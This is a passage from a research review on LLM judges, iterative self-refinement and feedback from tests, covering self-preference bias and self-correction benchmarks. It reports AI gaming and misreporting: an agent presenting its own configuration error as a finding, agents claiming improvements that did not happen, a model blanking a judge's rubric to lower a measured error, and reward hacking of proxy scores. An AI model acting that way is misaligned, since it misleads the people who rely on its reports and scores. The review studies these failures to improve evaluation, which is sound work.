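Among the Qwen2.5 models on the same requests, the remainder grew with model size. Versions with up to 3 billion parameters showed no extra preference for their own answers, but the excess was 5 points at 7 billion parameters, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability does not reduce the bias and can make it worse. Pombal and colleagues also report that the bias persists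 after they account for task difficulty. Models' preference for their own answers therefore seems to come partly from real favoritism, but mostly from error.

If a judge favors its own style, a developer can switch to a judge from another model family. That may not help when the judge can't solve the problem, because another model of the same ability may accept the same wrong answer. The loop then needs a stronger evaluator or outside information.

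Lenient evaluation matters even with the newest models, because their work can still fall short of a professional standard. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work and compared the results with what it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. If an evaluator preferred its own model's output to a better human version, a loop that relied on its choice would discard the human version.

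In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, a second opinion from the same model might not have helped. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An evaluator that read only the write-up would have found a clear result supported by numbers, because the mistake was in the set-up.

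Another Epoch project tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. They say in their subtitle that AI can't yet automate AI R&D, "but it will claim otherwise".

### How a generator learns to please its evaluator

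Even an evaluator that grades first drafts fairly can become too generous as the loop continues. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers mostly studied it in training, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. In a loop, the model stays the same, but the changes in the text it receives each round can be enough to cause reward hacking.

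Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. They tested GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, each time using the same model as both judge and author and giving both roles the same rubric. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested changes. The author then rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three paid readers with humanities backgrounds then scored each version by the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

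GPT-3.5 and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the readers', and in the last round the readers' scores fell. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising. In the other categories, the readers' scores either stopped rising after one round or began to fall.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the preceding conversation, and these scores stayed close to the readers'. The model, rubric and essay were the same, so the inflation came from the conversation in the judge's prompt.

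Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the readers', and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Twenty-three essays are too few to rule out a smaller gap when the two roles see different numbers of rounds, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. The effect was milder with GPT-4, whose scores rose above the readers', but the readers' scores recovered in later rounds.

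This is a reason to keep the evaluator's memory short. The evaluator in Anthropic's 2024 sample program sees only the latest draft, so its verdict can't be influenced by seeing that the generator followed its earlier suggestions.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) found a different pattern on a more objective task. Gemini transcribed tables, then criticised and revised its transcriptions for eight rounds, and a program compared the results with the correct tables. The table improved 92% of the time when Gemini acted on a real error, but got worse in 13 of 16 cases when it acted on an error that didn't exist, or in 13 of 20 when the authors classified the criticisms themselves. Some tables broke after the judge had given them 100 points and reported no errors, because the loop had no rule for stopping early. The generator acted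 on criticism whether or not it was correct, which was a bigger danger here than a gradual drift towards flattery.

Models are similarly obedient when the evaluator is a set of tests. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results for their code. The models could change only the code, and even the latest ones often did so to satisfy the incorrect feedback. Adding examples of faulty feedback to a model's training reduced some of this behavior.

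Tests that are correct but incomplete also cause trouble. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments in which agents repeatedly revised a program to improve its score on a proxy measure of performance. The agent raised the proxy score without improving performance on the real task in 73.8% of runs on GPU code and 46.8% of runs on algorithm problems.

Wahi describes the most complete failure, in a loop where one model rewrote the instructions of a judge model that rated code. The rewriting model was supposed to bring the judge's ratings closer to a set of reference scores, but it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings, and the harness filled each gap with a default score of 3. The reference scores averaged closer to 3 than the judge's usual 4s and 5s did, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92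 and the harness adopted the empty instructions.

Wahi's current design rejects any change that fails a fixed check, even if a model approves it. The test set also includes cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. But when a grader rejects a change, the generator keeps the objection in its conversation, so over several attempts it can still learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Wahi allows three attempts before abandoning the change.

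### Loops that take stagnation for progress

An evaluator in a loop that runs for weeks has many more chances to approve useless work. Park and Choi (2026) studied this problem in a small experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, making one change per cycle for six cycles. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on four features of the site: whether it had a clear call-to-action button, the page size, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator.

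Each run used one of three evaluators, with three runs per evaluator. The first accepted a change whenever the agent reported an improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the latest edits and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default and to watch for decoration that slows the page. The third accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Rejected changes were undone. The site began with an average of 33 sign-ups.

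| Evaluator | Helpful changes accepted | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 63% | 40% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 100% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. Its claims therefore couldn't distinguish helpful changes from others, and an evaluator that trusted them accepted everything. The simulator's perfect record follows from the rule it enforced. The middle row, for the stronger model, is more informative, but its percentages correspond to 5 of 8 helpful changes and 4 of 10 others, which is too few to say with confidence that the model did better than chance.

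In one run with the agent's own report, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page around a clear button, and then removed a verification step. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. Next it added customer praise above the button, an email box and a named testimonial. These additions are standard marketing advice, but they reduced sign-ups to 91. The early changes were plausible and effective, so an evaluator that judged only plausibility did well at first. It started to fail once the obvious improvements had been made, and by then a developer watching the loop would have had good reason to trust it.

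The stronger model had the same difficulty. It approved a styled header and a list of benefits because they seemed to make signing up easier, and the count fell by 23. It had the complete files and could work out the size of the page, but the files didn't show how visitors would respond. It also refused to remove a verification step because this would increase unverified sign-ups. The refusal counted as a mistake because the simulator scored the removal as a gain of 7, but a real business might well agree with the model.

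Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success was visible in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no errors. Half of the changes approved based on the agent's own report still achieved nothing.

They also tested whether seeing the simulator's figures helped the agent find better changes. The final count averaged 110 when the agent learned only whether its change had passed, and 113 when it also saw the figures. With three runs of each, that is no measurable difference. Stechly and colleagues had similarly found that a reliable verdict mattered more than detailed criticism on most tasks.

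The idea for the experiment came from a real website that an agent loop had run for about six weeks. The loop judged each cycle by whether it had produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated while visits, sign-ups and payments were flat or zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but the rule allowed it to count that observation as a new analysis and continue. After the operators replaced the rule with an outside check on real results, the next cycles shifted from analysis to releasing changes. This was a single deployment with no comparison, so other causes are possible.

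A weakness of the controlled experiment is that the researchers wrote the formula for sign-ups themselves. They made most decoration neutral or harmful, and a formula that rewarded testimonials would have made the agent and the stronger model look better. They defend the formula by citing research on controlled experiments with real websites, in which about two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. Real sign-ups also arrive late and vary by chance, so an evaluator that accepted only an immediate rise would reject some good changes and approve others because of chance.

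## Self-critique with no outside information

A model that rereads its own answer without outside information, such as a web page, a test result or a simulator's output, gets no new facts, so any improvement has to come from better use of what it already knows. That is possible in principle, because the model may have made a calculation error, overlooked a condition in the question, or answered without working the problem through. Huang and colleagues object by asking why a model that can correct its own answer didn't give the correct one in the first place.

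### The dispute of 2023

Self-Refine seemed to show that self-critique works. Madaan and colleagues tried it on seven tasks, and GPT-4's score rose on all of them, though only slightly in math. When GPT-4 had to write text containing up to 30 given words, its coverage score rose from 15 to 45. The share of well-named variables in its code rose from 27.4% to 56.2%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36%.

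In dialogue, the scores of 25.4 for the plain response and 74.6 for the refined one add up to 100 because judges compared the two. They preferred the refined response about three times in four, which doesn't mean its quality tripled.

The large gains came on tasks that have many acceptable answers and whose faults are easy to see in the output. In math, however, a wrong step can look just like a right one. ChatGPT's feedback on its own math was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if the remaining 6% of cases all involved wrong answers, it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

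Other researchers had also reported large gains on reasoning. A method published by Kim, Baldi and McAleer in 2023 added about 15 points on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues traced such gains to using an answer key to decide when to stop the loop. This kept the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones, as it had in their own GPT-4 test.

On a multiple-choice test, the answer key also provides a lot of information, because each request to try again means that the last option was wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 75.8% right at first. A program that crossed off each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds and reach 87.9% without any reasoning. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, which is 1.8 percentage points higher than guessing would achieve.

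When Huang and colleagues withheld the correct answers and let GPT-3.5 decide whether to keep its own, its score fell to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two. The wrong options on this test are usually plausible, so asking the model to look for problems can lead it to switch to one of them. GPT-4's score fell less, from 82% to 80% after two rounds. Rewording the prompt reduced the losses somewhat but never eliminated them. After one round, Llama 2's score on grade-school math fell from 62% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58% with a milder one.

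Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's gains came from a weak first prompt. In the word-inclusion task, the first prompt didn't clearly require the model to use every word, but the feedback prompt asked which words were missing. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words in a single call. Self-Refine's published result for the same model was 67%, after seven calls. Running Self-Refine on those better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

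In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work published up to May 2024 and found the same two problems, answer keys and weak first prompts, in most of the positive results. They concluded that no major study had fairly shown a model improving its answers through its own prompted feedback, except on tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. Models could revise well when they received reliable feedback, so the bottleneck was producing it.

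### Plans that a model can check action by action

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, December 2025). The paper tested models from October 2024, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on planning problems. These included Blocksworld, deliveries by truck and plane (Logistics), and a robot that needs keys to get through a set of rooms (Mini-Grid).

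The planning prompt contained the rules of the domain and, in most tests, 16 solved examples. A second call to the same model then judged the plan. For each action, it had to look up the action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write the state the action would produce. If this second call found a fault, the harness added the plan and the critique to the next planning prompt, for up to ten revisions. A separate program scored the final plans but sent the model no feedback.

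In one published example, the model's plan picked up block 2 in step 9, although step 6 had put block 3 on top of it. The model's critique correctly rejected the plan because block 2 wasn't clear, though it also wrongly stated that block 2 was no longer on the table.

This table gives Gemini's results. In the last column, a program that checks plans exactly took over the judging.

| Task | First plan | Self-critique | Exact checker |
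|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2, a smaller open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, improved a little on Logistics but not on Blocksworld.

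The critic's main remaining error was accepting faulty plans. It very rarely rejected a correct one, but each false acceptance ended the loop, so these errors accumulated from round to round. Taking a majority of five critiques raised accuracy on the larger Blocksworld problems from 79.7% to 84.6% and more than doubled the number of calls. Using two critiques, with a tie counting as a rejection, gave 84.5%.

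Most of the gain depended on the critique prompt. Bohnet and colleagues removed its parts one after another and reran the loop on 1,000 problems, starting each time from about 56%:

| Critique prompt | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and three steps for each action | 79.5% |
| Three steps, without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only an instruction to verify the plan by reasoning | 57.5% |

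Self-critique added only about one point with the most basic prompt, which partly explains why Stechly and colleagues had found so little benefit with GPT-4. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini with prompts from that earlier study. Step-by-step critique raised accuracy from 20.3% to 29.7% on problems written in plain English, and from 39.2% to 65% on problems written in a formal planning language.

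The improvement is real, but its source is less certain. The planning prompt told the model to write only the plan, while the critique prompt let it trace every action. Some of the gain may come from letting the model write out its reasoning, rather than from the critique itself. A fairer comparison would have let the model trace the actions before giving its first plan.

It is also unclear whether the content of the criticism mattered. Suppose that 56% of plans are correct, and that the critic accepts every correct plan and a third of the faulty ones. If the harness discarded rejected plans and asked for fresh ones that were equally likely to be correct, about 79% of accepted plans would be right, even though the planner never read a critique. Real problems differ in difficulty, so fresh attempts would probably do worse than 79%. Bohnet and colleagues do not report a comparison with this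 kind of resampling.

### Describing the task again

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Self-Thought, a method that replaces criticism of the answer with a description of the task. The model first answers the question, then describes the task in abstract terms: its variables, constraints and problem type. In a further call, the model solves the problem again, given that description and the earlier answer.

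After one round, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 87.8% on the Game of 24 and from 55% to 100% on sorting words. GPT-4o's rose from 41.3% to 65.3% on finding a checkmate in one move. On the same problems, Self-Refine lowered GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over five tasks from 30% to 25% and raised GPT-4o's from 34% to 36%.

Sorting and the Game of 24 both have standard procedures, and a description that spells out the procedure amounts to a better prompt. Wan and colleagues did test whether the separate step was necessary. On competition math from the AIME, the model did worse when it used the description prompt to answer directly than when it wrote the description first and then solved the problem. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

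In a variant for weaker models, GPT-4o-mini supplied the description, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 19.4% to 100% on the Game of 24. This is no longer self-correction, because the description came from a different model. Wan and colleagues also drew the description from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected an answer, and finding those cases requires an answer key.

### Refining against resampling

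Any loop makes extra calls, and a developer could use those calls to generate fresh answers instead. For questions with short answers, the usual method is *self-consistency*, in which the program sends the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (August 2026) combined repeated sampling with self-critique in *Refining Over Resampling*. Four small open-weight models each wrote eight solutions to a math problem, then spent four rounds continuing, criticising and correcting each solution before a vote among the eight final answers. They argue for refining because new samples soon repeat the same reasoning. On AIME 2024, the average number of distinct lines of reasoning grew only from about 1.2 in two samples to 2.5 in 32.

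Refinement beat a plain vote among eight solutions on most of the tests. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79% with the vote and 81.6% with refinement, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.8% and 56.2%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% and 58%. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods started with the same number of solutions but didn't use the same amount of computation. Generating eight solutions takes eight calls, whereas refining them takes 104. If sampling eight solutions takes eight times as much computation as sampling one, their figures imply that refinement used between 6 and 34 times as much as the vote, depending on the model. They didn't test a vote that used as much computation as refinement.

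The critique contributed little. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH500 with a critique, and to 55.6% when the corrector received the working without one. The critique therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained, and rewriting accounts for the rest. Because the starting score was so low, unfinished or unreadable first answers may explain part of the gain, as in Zhang's runs.

Individual corrections were also unreliable. For some models, they broke more answers than they repaired in certain rounds, though the final vote masked much of this. In a geometry problem that the paper presents as a success for self-critique, one solution had the right answer, 28 degrees, from the first round. In the second round, the critic objected and proposed an equation that would have made the angle negative. The corrector rewrote the solution, treated the wrong pair of angles as equal, and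 arrived at 28 again. Another of the eight solutions was right for two rounds and then changed to 112 degrees.

The next table puts results from these studies side by side, with the number of calls per question before and after the arrow.

| Task and model | Request to the model | Accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | Find problems, answer again | 75.8% → 38.1% | 1 → 3 |
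| Grade-school math, GPT-4 | Find problems, answer again | 95.5% → 91.5% | 1 → 3 |
| Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Verify the plan by reasoning | 56.1% → 57.5% | 1 → 3.4 |
| Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Check each action against the rules | 55.7% → 79.5% | 1 → 6.1 |
| Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini | Self-Refine | 38.8% → 25.5% | 1 → 3 |
| Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini | Describe the task, solve again | 38.8% → 87.8% | 1 → 3 |
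| MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four rounds on eight solutions, then vote | 29.4% → 58.0% | 8 → 104 |

On Blocksworld and the Game of 24, changing only the request moves the result by 22 points in one case and 62 in the other. Claims that a model can or can't correct itself therefore mean little without the prompt. The two losses at the top come from requests that don't specify how to check the answer.

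None of the gains in the table comes from a comparison at equal compute. Huang and colleagues show how much that can matter. On grade-school math, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% when it used three calls to answer, review and revise. A slightly older version of the model rose from 76.7% to 82.5% when it used three calls to produce three answers and a vote decided between them. When three copies of that older version debated their answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, accuracy was 83%. A vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

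Wan and colleagues found that Self-Thought matched or beat self-consistency voting on both models they show, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. But they gave Self-Thought as many rounds as self-consistency had samples, which allowed it more than twice as many calls. Five rounds take eleven calls, one for the first solution and two per round for a description and a new solution, while five samples take five.

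Even a comparison with equal numbers of calls can be unfair, because a revision prompt includes earlier drafts and critiques that the model has to read again. Tokens or total computation are a better measure. Voting also won't work for plans or essays, where two good answers may have hardly a line in common. For these tasks, the natural comparison keeps the same critic and budget but replaces each revision with a fresh attempt.

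### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained models to make a better second attempt, rather than only prompting them to. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, they began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition math problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% after being asked to correct any errors.

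They first tried imitation, training the model to reproduce examples of corrections collected from its own output. One set contained successful corrections the model had made itself, while the other paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts. They then added examples in which both answers were correct. The last two columns give shares of all problems, not of the wrong or right answers.

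| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Real corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Real corrections, plus correct answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, plus correct answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

A model trained only on real corrections kept changing right answers, while one trained on the fullest set of paired answers learned to change nothing. Imitation mostly taught the model how often to revise and hardly improved its ability to find errors.

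A second difficulty was that the examples contained the old model's mistakes, but training changes the mistakes a model makes. As training on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting the old errors in the examples but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts and strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The model makes two attempts at each problem, and a program compares both with the correct answer. If training rewarded only correctness, the model could do well by perfecting its first answer and repeating it, so SCoRe has two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model can raise its reward only by revising better. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement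 between them.

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points on math and 9.1 points on short programming exercises. On math, the original model lost 11.2 points by revising, so the trained model gained about 4.4. It needed no answer key once training was over. They also found that, with this model, using some samples for corrections became more effective than using all of them for independent answers. This is the best evidence here that revision can beat resampling with an equal number of samples, though only after training for that purpose.

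Later methods train self-correction in different ways. ReVISE trains a model to decide whether to stop or refine, S²R uses reinforcement learning to teach it to verify and correct its work, and STaSC fine-tunes small models on corrections they generated themselves. Wan and colleagues ran S²R and STaSC on AIME 2024 for five rounds each. S²R fixed six wrong answers but changed six right ones to wrong. STaSC changed three right answers to wrong in the first round, then neither fixed nor broke any more, which resembles the collapse into repetition that Kumar and colleagues had described. This evidence is thin, because the test had only 30 problems and was run by people proposing a rival method, but it doesn't suggest that training has solved the problem for small models.

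Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often check and abandon steps along the way, so they may already have reviewed an answer several times before giving it. When Wan and colleagues tested two of these models, one round of Self-Refine lowered the average score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 73% to 70% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 61%. On the Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1 corrected a third of its wrong answers but changed 45% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Self-Thought raised o3-mini's average to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's to 72%, much smaller gains than the older chat models made.

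A plausible explanation is that the remaining errors are ones the model's own checks missed, while telling it to criticize its answers still leads it to change good ones. The experiment doesn't establish this. Some of the losses may also come from formatting. Another method, which makes the model write a checklist, lowered o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 86.7% to zero, and bad arithmetic is unlikely to explain such a complete failure. Liu and Meng's tests of newer reasoning models also had mixed results, with small gains for some and losses for others.

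### Is judging easier than producing?

The case for self-critique often rests on an analogy with puzzles. Coloring a large network so that no two linked points share a color may take a long search, but checking a finished coloring only requires looking at each link. If mistakes are generally easier to recognize than to avoid, a model should be able to judge answers it couldn't reliably produce.

For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing it. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming politicians born in New York. The model has to think of a whole list at once, but it can check the names one at a time, and each check is easier than the original question. Similarly, checking a sentence for five required words is easier than writing the sentence. Bohnet and colleagues had the model judge a plan through a series of small checks against written rules, and accuracy dropped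 when they removed those checks from the prompt.

A check that is trivial for a program may still be hard for a model. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct colorings, often because it invented links in the graph. For many questions, checking an answer is also no easier than finding one. To judge an answer to a multiple-choice question about everyday life, a model has to know which option is right. To check the answer to a math word problem, it usually has to solve the problem again.

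Even where checking is easier, rereading can repair only certain errors. Bilal and colleagues use a simple model of this. Suppose a question has k possible answers, the answer a model is inclined to give is correct with probability λ, and with probability h a random slip makes it write one of the other answers instead. Its accuracy is then

```
accuracy = λ × (1 − h) + (1 − λ) × h / (k − 1)
```

The second term covers lucky slips, in which the model was inclined to give a wrong answer but wrote the right one by accident. With five options, λ = 80% and h = 10%, accuracy is 72% + 0.5%, or 72.5%. A critic that reversed every slip would raise accuracy only to 80%. It would also reverse the lucky slips, because a model inclined to give a different answer would judge the right one wrong.

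Voting over several samples can remove nearly all of these slips without any criticism. If nine samples in ten show the answer the model is inclined to give, a vote will nearly always return that answer, so voting reaches the same 80%. Bilal and colleagues argue that drawing more samples can't remove the slips because every sample is exposed to them, but this shows only that no single sample becomes more reliable. Revision has an advantage over voting when the model can use its earlier draft to find an answer it wouldn't otherwise have reached. Kumar and colleagues point out that strong models can often complete part of a proof when given the rest, even if they can't write the whole proof from scratch.

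The other 20% are questions the model tends to get wrong. If the model lacks a fact or has one wrong, the critic does too, because it is the same model. It checks the answer against the same flawed information and approves it. Asking five times, or in a fresh conversation, only repeats that check. A tendency to favor its own answers can make this worse, but even an impartial critic would fail in the same way.

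Tayal and colleagues cite work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning where self-criticism had not, which suggests that a different critic can find some of these errors. Breaking the answer into small steps helps with slips and overlooked conditions, but not with a missing fact. If a model has wrongly learned that a politician born in Boston was born in New York, it will put his name on a list of politicians born in New York and keep it after checking each name separately.

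## Feedback from tests, tools and exact checkers

An evaluator with outside information can catch mistakes that come from gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, if a model has learned the wrong birthplace for a politician, looking up the politician's biography can correct the error, but rereading the answer won't. A reliable evaluator also leaves correct answers alone, as the sound verifier did in Stechly and colleagues' experiments.

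*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, reports that almost every new system for critique and revision bases its criticism on an external signal, such as the result of running code or a retrieved document, and that papers on intrinsic self-correction have become rare. The survey gives no count, so this is an informed impression and not a measurement. It also cites an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change per revision fell by 55% over the rounds, but a single outside check in the third round increased it again.

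### What each signal can reveal

Chen and colleagues rank feedback signals by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they accept no false proof, followed by tests and compilers, then models acting as judges, and finally a model's own confidence. The most reliable signals cover the fewest tasks, because a proof checker needs a formal proof, while a model can produce a confidence estimate for any task.

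A compiler reports code that breaks the rules of the programming language, usually with a line number, but it accepts valid code that does the wrong thing. Tests catch some of that code by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not where, and a passing test covers only the inputs tried. Tests that a model writes for its own code are weaker evidence because they often share the code's mistakes.

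A constraint checker compares a draft with explicit rules, such as a word limit or the conditions for each action in a plan. It can list every violation of those rules, but it misses any requirement that nobody wrote down. Retrieved documents can supply a missing fact or contradict a false claim. However, they may be out of date or the model may misread them, and a search that finds no contradiction doesn't prove the claim.

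Running the finished program exposes faults that are hard to find by reading code. The evaluator in Anthropic's harness used the music program in a browser and found instruments without controls. But such testing exposes faults only in the features the evaluator tries.

### Repairing code from error messages

Code is convenient for measuring the value of external feedback because a harness can run every draft. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (257). When a program failed its tests, the model received the problem, its latest program and the error message, and tried again, up to four times. The table gives the share of problems solved.

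| Model | HumanEval: first try | After 1 repair | After 4 | MBPP: first try | After 1 repair | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 85.6% | 92.6% |
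| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 85.2% | 92.2% |

Every model improved on both sets, but the loop stopped as soon as a program passed, so no score could have fallen and only the size of the gains is informative. Some gains came from fixing answer formatting. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro started below the lighter Flash model partly because its reasoning sometimes got mixed up with its code. The same tests were used for both feedback and scoring, so a repaired program may still fail on inputs they don't cover.

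Most of the benefit came in the early rounds of repair. Across the seven models, 229 first programs failed on HumanEval. The first repair fixed 34% of them, and the second, third and fourth fixed 14%, 12% and 4% of those still failing at each point. This decline would be expected if the easy errors are fixed first.

Repair rates also depended on the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong result. An error message about an undefined name identifies the fault, but when a program gives a wrong result, the model has to find the flaw in the program's logic. Wrong results were also the most common failure. On MBPP, whose problems are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of programs that gave wrong results.

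Arimbur also compared repair with drawing five fresh answers and counting a problem as solved if any of them passed.

| Model | Repair: solved | Tokens | Fresh answers: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

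Repair did better than the other method with two models, tied with one, and did worse with the smallest. The two methods used different randomness settings, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

The token counts probably make repair look more efficient than it is. The repair loop stopped at the first program that passed, while the other method drew five answers to every problem. A harness that can run tests could stop that method early too. For Llama 3.3 70B, one answer to each problem took about 46,000 tokens, and about 17% of first programs failed. Drawing four more answers only for the problems where the first program failed would bring the total to roughly 78,000 tokens, fewer than repair used. By the same estimate, fresh answers would also use fewer tokens than repair for the other three models, provided that hard problems don't need much longer answers than easy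 ones.

A repair prompt contains the failed program as well as the error message, and the program itself may hinder the repair. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested the parts separately on three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The test used 290 model-problem pairs for which all eight earlier programs had failed. Each method got four more attempts, and a solution had to pass both the visible and the hidden tests.

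| Added to the problem | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program and facts from running the tests | 26 |
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |

Showing these models their failed code made success less likely, and adding the test results only offset that loss. The generic advice had the same layout as the test results, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the recovery. But in a small separate sample, generic advice did better than test results. These models are much smaller than the ones in Arimbur's comparison, where only the smallest model did worse with repair.

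### When the feedback is complete and correct

When a repair fails after a vague error message, either the message or the model could be responsible. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a study from September 2026, removed the first possibility. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check exactly, in three families of 480 tasks each:

- *exact length*: reach a set word count while keeping certain words or phrases
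- *lexical*: use required words, in some tasks at set positions or at the ends of sentences
- *compositional*: write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length range

After each failed draft, the program reported every remaining violation. For length, the report gave the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing words. The same program determined whether a draft had succeeded. Each model could revise up to eight times.

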